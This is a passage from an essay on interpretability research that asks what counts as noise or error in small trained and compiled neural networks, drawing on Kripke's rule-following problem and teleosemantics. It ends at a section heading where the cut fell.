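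McCracken and colleagues also explained a second observation that Zhong and colleagues had set aside. Zhong and colleagues had found circular embeddings in only 34 percent of their accurate one-layer networks, and remarked that more noise appeared when they plotted the others too. McCracken and colleagues traced the non-circular plots to the plotting method, principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the data vary most. These networks also used ordinary waves, but the method had paired waves of different frequencies, which trace a looping curve instead of a circle when plotted against each other.

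McCracken and colleagues tested their description by replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves, and accuracy did not drop in a wide range of training settings. But this test can't detect a component that changes the logits without changing the answers, as the doubled waves mostly do. The paper also leaves open how many neurons each frequency requires, and why networks with a trained embedding or extra layers use only a few frequencies while simpler networks use all of them.

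He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied one of these simpler networks, with 512 neurons and no attention, which adds modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, all 11 possible frequencies appeared, and the phases spread evenly around the circle. They claim a full mechanistic interpretation. Their central proof concerns an idealized network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of setting negative ones to zero, and that has the same number of neurons for every frequency and exactly balanced phases.

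Up to a common scale, this idealized network gives every answer −1, then adds 11.5 to the right answer and 5.75 to twice each of the two inputs. For 3 + 9, the answer 12 scores 10.5, while 6 and 18 score 4.75 each. The paper labels the two smaller peaks "noise terms", but they are as exact as the signal. They come from the Pizza's factor, which squaring turns into cos²((x − y)/2):

cos²((x − y)/2) cos(x + y − z) = ½ cos(x + y − z) + ¼ cos(2x − z) + ¼ cos(2y − z)

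Added up over all the frequencies, the three terms peak at a + b, 2a and 2b.

By the same algebra, the doubled waves' score, −cos(x − y) cos(x + y − z), equals −½ cos(2x − z) − ½ cos(2y − z), so these waves lower the scores of 2a and 2b. The component that Zhong and colleagues took for a leftover therefore reduces the peaks that He and colleagues call noise.

The proof does not cover ReLU, or networks like the modulo-113 one that use only a few frequencies. To justify the squaring, He and colleagues substituted it for ReLU in the network they had trained, and every answer stayed right. Substituting the eighth power also kept every answer right, but it raised the loss from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.051, so a substitution can preserve the answers and still change the network's outputs considerably.

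### Tests that do not mention the right answers

Could anyone have known in 2023, before Yip and colleagues' work, that the doubled circles did something? Four signs that a remainder is noise can be checked without the true sums: it differs from one training run to the next, it shrinks in wider or longer-trained networks, it has no description shorter than a list of its values, and removing it barely changes the network's own outputs. A fifth sign, a lower loss when the remainder is removed, requires the true sums.

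The table applies them to the doubled waves, the peaks at 2a and 2b, and the irregular spacing of the neurons' phases. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases in Yip and colleagues' main network averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as the gaps between points scattered at random.

| Remainder | Differs between runs | Shrinks with width | No short description | Barely changes outputs |
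|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled waves | No, present in about 84 percent of neurons | Yes | No | Few answers change, but the logits change a lot |
| Peaks at 2a and 2b | No, in the idealized network | No, in the idealized network | No | Answers stay the same, but the logits change |
| Irregular phases | Yes | Yes, in idealized networks | None known | Yes, an error of 3 to 5 percent |

Comparing networks trained from different starting points would have correctly shown that the doubled waves are not noise, since they appear in most neurons of most networks. But the key frequencies fail this test, and nobody would call them noise either. In Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, they were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. McCracken and colleagues address this by renumbering the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1, after which neurons from different networks look alike. A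 researcher then has to decide how much renumbering to allow, since allowing enough of it reduces what varies between runs from almost everything about a network to almost nothing.

**Width and further training.** McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each of three designs at four widths, from 512 neurons to about 16,000. Secondary waves became rarer as the networks widened. If whatever becomes rarer with width is noise, then the doubled waves are noise, yet in a network of 512 neurons they keep the scores from collapsing on nearly opposite pairs. This test fails because the wider network is a different network, much like Kripke's speaker with an enlarged brain.

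Judging a partly trained network by its fully trained version is misleading in the same way, because the earlier network may rely on parts that the later one barely uses. After 600 passes through the training data, removing a doubled circle from one of Zhong and colleagues' networks cut its accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Once the network was fully trained, removing the doubled circles lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

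The width test does better on the irregular phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for three idealized networks, one built from cosines, one from square waves and one from both. The effect of scattering the phases therefore fades with width. But the second result also means that networks with visibly different weights all approach perfect accuracy as width grows, so a wide network's accuracy can't show whether the corners of a square wave are noise around a cosine or the cosine is a smoothed square wave.

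In 2023, Zhong and colleagues confirmed by running every input that the neurons double the angle, but nobody had a short description of how. The details were just a long list of numbers until a formula for them appeared a year later. Failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was thorough, and no general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, as mathematicians have proved. Whether a description is short also depends on the language used. The looping embeddings that Zhong and colleagues studied looked irregular when drawn but were simple when written as pairs of waves.

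The opposite mistake is also possible. Mains hum in a recording is easy to describe as a steady tone at 50 or 60 hertz, but sound engineers call it noise because they want the voice. Similarly, the peaks at 2a and 2b have a one-line formula, and He and colleagues call them noise only because the task was to find a + b.

**The network's own outputs.** This is the most useful of the four tests. It would have caught the doubled waves if researchers had applied it to the logits, but it misses them when applied to the answers. Averaging over all questions would also understate the doubled waves, since they matter most for nearly opposite pairs. The test can also help show that a component is unimportant. In another network, which had two layers of neurons, Zhong and colleagues removed the cutoff from the second layer. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the loss fell by only 5 percent, which supports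 their conclusion that this cutoff does nothing.

### What "noise" refers to

These papers use "noise" in several senses. When Yip and colleagues plan a complete error bound, they define a noise term as the difference between the actual network and their simplified model of it, so a better description has less noise even though the network hasn't changed. *Latent Algorithmic Structure* reports signal-to-noise ratios in which the noise is a variance over randomly drawn phases, which is a property of a population of networks rather than of any single one. The noise terms in He and colleagues' paper are scores that favor wrong answers, so they are noise only relative to the task.

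None of these is a property of one network's weights alone. Still, calling something noise can convey more than ignorance. It is informative to say that the irregular phases vary from run to run, that their effect fades with width, that no one has found a pattern in them and that they shift the integral by 3 to 5 percent. Each of these claims can be checked without the true sums. Someone who also calls the irregularity noise is predicting that nobody will find a rule behind it. The doubled waves show how such a prediction can fail. This one is still open, since Yip and colleagues say they hope to understand how the network distributes its rectangles.

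## Transformers with a proved accuracy at finding the largest number

Researchers can assume that whatever their description of a network leaves out lowers its accuracy as much as possible, and then work out how accurate the network must still be. They don't have to predict whether anyone will find a rule behind the omitted part. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The accuracy they could guarantee was often far below the real accuracy, but to prove anything they had to write down what counts as a right answer.

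### Attending to large numbers and copying them

The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences. Each network has a single attention layer and no neurons after it. Their average accuracy over all sequences was 0.9992, which is about 13,400 wrong answers per network. Because these networks make mistakes, matching a network's answers is different from matching the correct answers. The two were equivalent for the modulo-113 network, which made no mistakes.

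The network answers at the last position, where attention gives each of the four numbers a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number's weight is proportional to e raised to a score, which rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1. So 41 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 40. The network also has a table with a row of 64 logits for each number, and it averages the four numbers' rows using these weights. In most rows the highest logit is the one for that number, so attending to a number usually copies it to the output.

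In the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, nearly all the weight goes to 50, because 31, the next largest number, is 19 lower and gets less than a billionth of the weight. The sequence 40, 39, 39, 39 is harder because the 40 gets only about 53 percent of the weight and the three 39s share the rest, so the answer depends on the details of two rows.

The copying table is unreliable for the smallest numbers. On average across the networks, a number's own logit is sure to be the highest in its row only for numbers above about 6.6. Given 3, 3, 3, 3, a network reads out row 3 however it distributes its attention, and the highest logit there may belong to another number. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. A random training set would contain about 55 of them, so getting them wrong would have added little to the training loss. They can account for at most about 18 percent of the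 average network's mistakes. Many of the others presumably occur when the largest number is close to the rest, as in 40, 39, 39, 39.

The description leaves out several smaller components, such as the effect of a number's position on its attention score. When Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993, and they concluded that the effect was unimportant. But average accuracy, like average loss, can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse.

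### Assuming the worst about the remainder

Gross and colleagues replace the missing activity with the most damaging value it can take across inputs, rather than with zero or its average. They call this pessimal ablation.

For example, suppose that attention gives the right answer a lead of 7 over its closest rival, and that the path carrying the last number around the attention layer can reduce this lead by at most 3, whatever that number is. The right answer then wins for all 64 possible last numbers, and the researcher has checked them all at once. If the lead were only 2, the proof would have to count all 64 cases as wrong, even if the path changed the answer in only one.

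Worst-case ablation doesn't favor zero over the average. But finding the most damaging value, unlike finding the average, requires knowing the right answer, because the most damaging value is the one that most hurts that answer. Worst-case ablation therefore applies the standard of correctness to the remainder as well as to the network's final answers.

A worst-case proof also counts helpful components against the network if its description omits them. In the modular adders, the doubled waves support the right answer just where the main waves are weakest. A proof that omitted these waves would have to assume that they opposed the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy would fall, and the researchers would have a reason to look at the waves again. Measuring accuracy after deleting the waves gave the researchers no such reason.

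### What each proof guarantees

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of running that calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy without a circuit description. The shortest proof involves no calculation and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0.

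The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of values each input can take, 64. The computation for brute force grows with the fifth power, since there are 64⁴ sequences and 64 logits to calculate for each. The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. For 50, 12, 31, 7, the researchers consider simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 7 and fill the other places with copies of one number from the original, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. They prove that if the network answers 50 to all of these, it also answers 50 to the original, because mixing 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two does alone. The proof also assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers.

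The sub-cubic proofs use more of the circuit. Since attention falls off so quickly, they treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one case and assume the worst about which of them occur. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5. The proofs don't cover sequences with another number inside the gap, so these count as wrong. For the network the researchers studied most closely, these were about 6.9 percent of all sequences.

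| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences not proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 13,400 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, but it does not cover about 774,000 sequences that the average network gets right.

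The averaging step in the last two rows handles quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose that one component adds k to the right answer's lead and another subtracts k, where k depends on the last number and runs from 0 to 10. Together they always contribute 0. A researcher who takes the worst case of each separately gets 0 from one and −10 from the other, though no single last number produces both. If she moves the average behavior of one component into the other before taking worst cases, the false −10 disappears. With this step, the proof guarantees twice the accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

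Gross and colleagues also estimate how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers a researcher would still have to look up. For brute force, this is one logit for each sequence and possible answer, or 2³⁰. For the cubic proof, they report about 2¹⁴, which fits the 12,800 entries in the tables it uses (three of 64 by 64 and two of 4 by 64). This measure doesn't depend on which answers are right.

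### Small errors that multiply

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, one pattern, in which the score depends only on the number being attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole table of scores with its strongest patterns leaves a small error. But the shortest proofs save computation by not multiplying out the matrices, so they have to bound the error from the remainders of the four matrices separately.

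For the network studied most closely, the researchers calculated how far apart the error could push two scores in the same row. On this scale, increasing a number by one corresponds to a difference of about 7.

| Method | Largest difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Use the largest stretch of their product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each | 43 | 6 |
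| Bound entries one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The four remainders stretch by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 31. Their product would stretch that much only if the output of each matrix pointed exactly along the direction that the next one stretches most. The directions don't line up, and the product stretches by at most 7.6. But a proof can't use 7.6 unless someone shows why they don't line up or multiplies out the matrices. A proof that uses 31 allows an error of 14 steps, so it can't even rule out that the network attends to 30 more than to 40. On average, proofs that bound the attention error this way guarantee an accuracy of 0.316, against 0.675 for those that use bounds that take more computation.

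Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless error. They use "noise" for components that "defy mechanistic understanding and appear to us as" noise, so the word describes the limits of the researchers' understanding. They also tested how random the four remainders were, and found that the entries look close to normally distributed. Replacing them with random values a hundred times gave a largest difference of about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above this. The errors are bigger for bigger numbers. The researchers suggest that this is because the largest number in a sequence tends to be further ahead of the others when it is high, so errors there do less harm. If they are right, even these nearly random matrices have a pattern that training can explain.

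The paper gives two interpretations of its weak guarantees that are in tension. In one place it suggests that they reveal gaps in mechanistic understanding. In another it speculates that there may often be no short explanation of why small errors don't compound, in which case a weak guarantee doesn't reveal a missing mechanism. The random replacements favor the second view here, since they predict an error of about the right size without any knowledge of the circuit. To improve the guarantees, the paper proposes replacing worst cases with typical ones. That would make them much stronger, but it would also mean assuming again that the remainder behaves like noise, which was a little wrong even for this network.

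The proofs also contain an idealization, because the general argument is about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the calculation rounds them. Gross and colleagues describe how to close this gap but leave the work for later.

### The standard as a parameter

All of the theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is a sequence, l its label, M(t) the network's logits, f a scoring function and b the guaranteed score. E is the average over a distribution of labeled sequences. In the paper, l is the largest number in t, f is 1 if the highest logit is on l and 0 otherwise, and all 16,777,216 sequences count equally.

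Changing any of these gives a different theorem about the same weights. If the distribution contained only sequences of four equal numbers below 7, accuracy might be very low. If l were defined as the smallest number in the sequence, the average network's accuracy would be below 0.1 percent.

The same form of theorem can guarantee fidelity instead of correctness if M's own answers serve as the labels and a simplified network S is scored in place of M, which would score 1 by definition. The score is then the share of sequences on which S agrees with M, including those that M gets wrong. If M answers 5 to 3, 3, 3, 3, then S counts as right if it answers 5 and wrong if it answers 3. The worst value for the remainder also changes, because it is now whichever value moves S away from 5.

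This difference does not appear when the description is "it outputs the largest number", because the answers that description predicts are the true labels. An appendix describes the paper's theorems as measuring the difference between the network's actual and purported behavior, which fits either reading.

The paper also proposes using the tightness of a bound to measure how faithful an interpretation is. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41 percent of the variance in the guarantees. But a faithful description tightens a lower bound on accuracy only where it helps prove that answers are right. Correctly predicting all 13,400 mistakes would not tighten it. Those predictions would tighten an upper bound, which Gross and colleagues expect to be straightforward to prove.

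### Later guarantees

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test for explanations of neural networks. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that returns a guaranteed accuracy, then judges the explanation by how high the guarantee is and how little computation the program needs to find it. The standard is still accuracy on a chosen distribution.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs without writing each one by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations of many layers from one short list of active features. If y is the label and D(x) is the crosscoder's version of the final activations, then

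‖M(x) − y‖ ≤ ‖M(x) − D(x)‖ + ‖D(x) − y‖

The first term on the right measures the network's fidelity and doesn't depend on the label, so a researcher can replace the labels without measuring fidelity again. Only the second term, which compares the description with the label, has to be recomputed, and that doesn't require the network.

The fidelity term grows from layer to layer because each layer can magnify the incoming error. If every layer doubled that error and added 0.1 of its own, the bound after four layers would be 1.5. The paper's method gives no useful guarantee for the whole of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, though it does within single layers. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent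 while barely worsening reconstruction. This makes the description easier to use in a proof but doesn't change the language model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) judges a circuit against the full network. For image networks, its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous region of inputs. They can also guarantee agreement when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with any values in a continuous range, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one replacement. Neither guarantee requires knowing what the image shows.

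### Who chose the largest number?

Kripke held that "malfunctioning" is incomplete until someone names the program that the machine is supposed to be running. Gross and colleagues specify that their networks are supposed to output the largest number, and their claim is conditional on that standard, so someone who would have preferred the smallest number can still accept the theorem. Stating the standard answers the complaint that the researchers assumed it without saying so, but it doesn't show that these weights ought to produce the largest number. The researchers chose the standard because they trained the networks to meet it, which is a fact about the training and its designers.

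The skeptic can then ask what those designers meant by "largest". For four numbers they could answer with a complete list of labels. Gross and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of 20 numbers, and there are about 10³⁶ such sequences. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent across them, though nobody will ever list most of them. The labels for the unlisted sequences come from a rule, and the skeptic can suggest that by "largest" the researchers may have meant a function that differs from the usual one on those sequences.

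A mathematician would reply that the proof uses the definition of the largest number as the one that no other exceeds, and that its steps would fail for a different function. The skeptic will then ask what "exceeds" means, but that question is about how people use words and applies equally to every proof in mathematics, so it gives no special reason to doubt a claim about a network.

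## Networks trained on wrong sums, and networks compiled from a known program

The modular adders and the largest-number networks all learned from correct labels. Those labels always matched the function the researchers had in mind, so nobody had to choose which of the two to judge answers by. Physicists at the University of Maryland made the two differ by training networks on sums they had deliberately falsified. Other researchers write a program first and convert it into weights, so the intended steps exist before the network does.

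### Falsified sums

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks to add modulo 97. In their main experiment they trained on half of the 9,409 ordered pairs and replaced the labels of 35 percent of these, about 1,650 pairs, with random numbers. For example, 60 + 50 might be labeled 40 instead of 13. The test pairs kept their true sums. Each of the network's 500 neurons adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second and squares the total. There is no attention layer.

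What the networks learned depended on the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Training pairs, scored by their labels | Training pairs, scored by addition | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | about 65% | near 100% |
| 5 | between 65% and 100% | between 65% and 100% | near 100% |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 20 | guessing | guessing | guessing |

Without weight decay, the network memorized the false labels and still added correctly on pairs it had never seen. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the sum even for pairs with false labels, although training pushed it towards those labels. Doshi and colleagues put "true" and "correct" in quotation marks when they describe such answers.

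To work out which neurons did what, the researchers also measured how far a single frequency dominates each neuron's weights. In the network without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, periodic and non-periodic. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the falsified pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the test pairs and the other training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell and the network still gave the labels it had memorized.

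The measure of periodicity doesn't use labels, so anyone can confirm from the weights that the network contains two mechanisms. But the weights don't show which one interferes with the other. On a falsified pair, the logits have two peaks, one at the label and one at the sum. Without weight decay, the label's peak is higher, so the network answers 60 + 50 with 40. Judged by the training labels, the non-periodic neurons produced the right answer despite interference from the periodic ones, whereas judged by addition, the periodic neurons supported the right answer and the others spoiled it.

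Ablation can't settle whether the labels or addition should be the standard of correctness. Removing the non-periodic neurons lowers training accuracy from nearly 100 percent to about 65 percent when measured against the labels, but presumably raises it when measured against addition, since the peak at the sum remains. Under either standard, the pruned network agrees with the original network on only about 82 percent of all pairs.

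The tests for noise that don't depend on right answers also disagree. The false labels are random, so no description of them is shorter than a list, and by that test they are noise. But they fail the test that noise can be removed without changing the answers, because removing them changes more than one answer in six.

The non-periodic neurons also help with addition. Squaring produces unwanted terms, as in He and colleagues' idealized network, and in networks with little or no weight decay the non-periodic neurons help to cancel them. These terms hardly affect the answers, but they affect the loss. As the researchers removed non-periodic neurons from the network without weight decay, the loss on the test pairs went both up and down, because they were removing false labels and useful corrections together. So even if addition is the standard, it is partly wrong to call these neurons noise.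 With heavy weight decay, the network instead cancels the terms with secondary frequencies in the periodic neurons, which Doshi and colleagues left for later study.

### Programs turned into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations roughly match what attention layers and neurons can do. One such program calculates, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, neurons mark each x with a 1, and an attention layer averages the marks up to the current position.

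The compiled network does not match its program exactly. A RASP program either selects a position or doesn't, but attention gives every position some weight. The compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100, so a position the program doesn't select gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of one it does. A marker at the start of the sequence, the default when the program selects nothing, can get e⁻⁵⁰ times the weight, or about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to change the result in ordinary computer arithmetic. Neurons that calculate a numerical function sort their input into ranges and return one value for each range, and the compiler places the ranges around the inputs known to be possible.

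Few people would object to calling even small departures of this kind errors. Nanda and colleagues fitted their cosine formula to a network that was already trained, but a compiled network is built to carry out a program written beforehand, so a mismatch counts as a fault in the network. Unlike a list of right answers, the program also specifies the intermediate steps.

Whether a sum of attention scores is a mistake depends on the program, as one construction that the compiler doesn't allow shows. Suppose a program should select every position that meets condition A or condition B. Adding the two attention scores gives 2 to positions that meet both conditions and 1 to those that meet only one. After multiplication by 100, nearly all the attention goes to positions that meet both, if there are any. This is a serious fault in a program for "A or B", but Lindner and colleagues use the same sums,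 with a different setting for the default marker, to carry out "A and B". Kripke's point that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program applies exactly to these weights, but here we can consult the program.

A program can also fall short of what its author wanted. One of the compiled programs sorts numbers by counting, for each number, how many are no larger, and moving it to that place. Two equal numbers get the same place, so the program fails on lists with repeats. Lindner and colleagues don't count this as an error, because they named the program "sort_unique" and restricted it to lists without repeats. If they had called it "sort", the same weights would have a bug. In *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of 121 compiled programs, a language model asked to write the programs got only 57 of 101 test cases right. A transformer compiled from one of the other 44 would match its program,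 but the program itself would be wrong.

### When training changes a compiled network

Compiled networks are wasteful, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them smaller. They trained a single matrix to compress the network's activations into fewer dimensions, penalizing differences from the original in both the answers and each layer's output. The network that counts x's shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting noticeably worse.

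The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced "the error" to the variable that holds each number's new place. The original uses a separate dimension for each possible place, while the compressed network seems to use one dimension whose value gives the place. Since the answers are still almost always right, this is an error only because the designers had specified how the network should sort as well as what it should output. Lindner and colleagues also remark that such differences could reveal how networks naturally represent things. On that view, the aim is to explain the compressed network, and the program has turned out to be a false description of it.

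Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 more realistic transformers by training them to follow known circuits, nearly all from compiled programs. They paired parts of the program with parts of the new network, replaced the activity of both parts in a pair with their activity on another input, and penalized any difference between the program's output and the network's. With this penalty alone, a network can learn to compute 3x + 2 with a part that behaves just as the circuit requires while other parts also influence the answer. So they also penalized the network whenever swapping activity outside the circuit changed its answer.

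The 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely passed both tests on all the validation data. Replacing activity outside the circuit with its average also had no effect, but replacing it with zero did. They write that this may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", or that zero ablation is unreliable. Their penalty would also explain the effect, because it allows parts outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, which only zero ablation removes.

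The designers can decide whether a constant belongs to the circuit, just as they decided how much a numerical answer may change. They counted only changes of at least 0.05, so a network that reports the fraction of x's as 1/6 instead of 1/5 has not changed its answer by their standard.

### Rival verdicts on one answer

Compiled networks have a standard of correctness because someone supplied the program they were compiled from. For the networks trained on false labels, several things could serve as the standard, and they give different answers to 60 + 50 when its label is 40.

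| Source of the standard | The network answers 40 (no weight decay) | The network answers 13 (weight decay 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | Depends on what they wanted | Depends on what they wanted |
| Selection history | Right | Right, if the periodic neurons' function is to add |
| The training labels | Right | Wrong |
| The whole training procedure | Right | Right |
| The community's practice | Wrong | Right |

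### The designer's intention

A trained network has makers, unlike Kripke's machine that fell from the sky. The makers' intention exists independently of the weights, so using it to identify errors is not circular.

But the experimenters' intention may be mixed. Doshi and colleagues say that they forced the network to memorize incorrect examples and learn the rule at the same time. They wanted the network to answer 40, in the sense that the experiment would have been less interesting otherwise, but they also regarded 40 as incorrect. Similarly, a teacher might plant a mistake in a worksheet to see which pupils copy it. The pupils who copy it are wrong only because the teacher's intention for them differs from her intention for the experiment. Nobody has a separate intention for a network, like the teacher's for her pupils, unless they want to use the network for adding.

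People who train a network also rarely have intentions about its inner steps. Those who trained the modulo-113 network wanted it to give sums and had no view about whether it used cosines. Their intention makes a wrong sum an error, but it doesn't justify calling the unexplained 5 percent of the logits' variance noise. Language models are even further from having a specification. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which extends the InterpBench collection, reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

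Even a written specification can be ambiguous. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes transformers with hand-written weights, which the researchers rebuilt from a 200-word description. On algorithmic tasks, all 13 rebuilt models answered every hidden test question correctly. On language tasks, the rebuilt models were about 1.4 points less accurate than the originals, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals', against 0.51 for models rebuilt without a description. Where a rebuilt model and its original disagree, the description may be compatible with both answers.

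The skeptic asks what the trainers of the largest-number networks meant by "largest". The same question can be asked about every designer, and appealing to the designer can't answer it.

### Selection history

Teleosemantics is the theory that what a state represents depends on its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who work on it usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so on this view pumping is the heart's function. A heart that doesn't pump is then defective even though nobody designed it.

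Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers Kripke by appealing to what explains past success. Male hoverflies follow a rule for how to turn when a female's image crosses the eye at a given speed. A skeptic could propose a bent rule, under which the fly should destroy itself at certain speeds that no fly has ever met. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote her reply that the bent rule fits every past success, but that males did not succeed in catching females because their behavior coincided with it. Similarly, following quus is not what helped our ancestors.

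Karen Neander developed a related theory of perception. Flies reliably produce a certain state in a toad's nervous system, and toads with that state caught more flies, so the state's function is to respond to things like flies.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models and says that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference seems harmless, since a feature's function depends on why the feature persisted. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that represents each word by a list of numbers, and concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which words appear. If so, a list is accurate when it fits those contexts, regardless of what the word means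 to a speaker.

By the standard of selection history, the case of the networks without weight decay is clear. The non-periodic neurons took their final form because they reduced the loss on the false labels, so producing those labels is one of their functions, and the answer 40 is a success. Millikan's reply to the skeptic doesn't avoid this conclusion. She could dismiss the bent rule because no fly had ever met the speeds where it bends, but training covered all 1,650 falsified pairs many times, and the rule "add, except on these pairs" explains the network's low training loss.

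This account comes closer than the others to a test for when a remainder is noise, because it separates what training selected from by-products like the heart's thumping. In principle, a researcher could tell the two apart by tracing how each component changed the loss during training. The doubled waves in the modular adders would probably count as functional, since they support the right answer where the main waves are weak.

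Its best-known difficulty is Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary creature that forms by chance and matches a person molecule for molecule. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that Swampman has no selected functions and therefore no thoughts about anything, which it calls arguably a bad result. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts part of this, granting that a new Swampman would not immediately represent anything definite.

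Anyone could make a network version of Swampman by typing the weights of a trained adder into a file by hand. On this account, the copy might have no function, and so no way to malfunction. That seems less strange for a network than for a person, since one piece of metal can be a faulty key while another of exactly the same shape is just an offcut.

A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests an alternative that ignores history, in which a thing may be optimized in the sense that we can predict it well by supposing that it aims at something. But supposing that Doshi and colleagues' network without weight decay aims at the sums correctly predicts only about 82 percent of its answers, while supposing that it aims at the sums except on the falsified pairs predicts nearly all of them.

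*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also doesn't appeal to history. It identifies what a part of a network represents by the part's role in a simpler causal model of the network. In one of its examples, a part treats two different inputs as the same. The natural description is that the part misrepresents the inputs, which makes the network give the wrong label. But a skeptic could match the part with a slightly different variable, "the same, or one of these two", which it always represents correctly.

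Selection also needs something to select for. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes the states whose content it explains are already used in an organized way. An animal's body provides that use, but for a network, people decided that the highest logit is the answer and chose the labels to compare it with. Much of the authority of selection history therefore comes from the people who set up the training.

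### The training objective

If the training objective is only the loss on the training labels, then it makes 40 right but sets no standard for the 4,700 test pairs, because the network could give any answer to them without changing its training loss. The objective may still seem simpler to use than the history, because programmers write it down exactly, anyone can calculate it, and it shaped the weights.

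The standard could also include the pressure towards small weights, but this pressure applies to the network as a whole. Suppose that memorizing the label 40 lowers the loss by 3 units and requires one extra unit of weight. Memorizing is then worthwhile if the penalty per unit of weight is 1, but not if it is 5. The better answer to 60 + 50 would depend on the penalty, which is odd because the correct sum doesn't. Doshi and colleagues didn't use such a penalty. Their training method shrinks the weights directly at each step, so no single written formula combines the loss with the size of the weights.

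Randomly switching off neurons during training, updating the weights after smaller batches of examples, or providing more data also led networks to ignore false labels. Batch normalization left the non-periodic neurons in place but reduced their output. If the whole training procedure is the standard of correctness, the right answer depends on all of these settings.

The networks with a weight decay of 20 make it hard to accept that the training procedure sets the standard of correctness. They learned to add and reached full accuracy on the test pairs, but then their weights shrank towards zero until they performed no better than chance. By the procedure's standard, losing the ability to add would count as an improvement.

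Barman and colleagues consider a version of this proposal for language models. The objective determines how probable each next word should be in each type of context, so it seems to cover contexts that never occurred in training, as a disposition does. They answer that this helps only if new contexts follow the same statistical pattern as the old ones, and the skeptic will ask what justifies that assumption. They also reply to the suggestion that engineers could build the right rule into the model. Transformers can carry out any computable procedure, so one could be programmed to add, but that doesn't show that a model can learn to follow new rules.

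### A community's practice of correction

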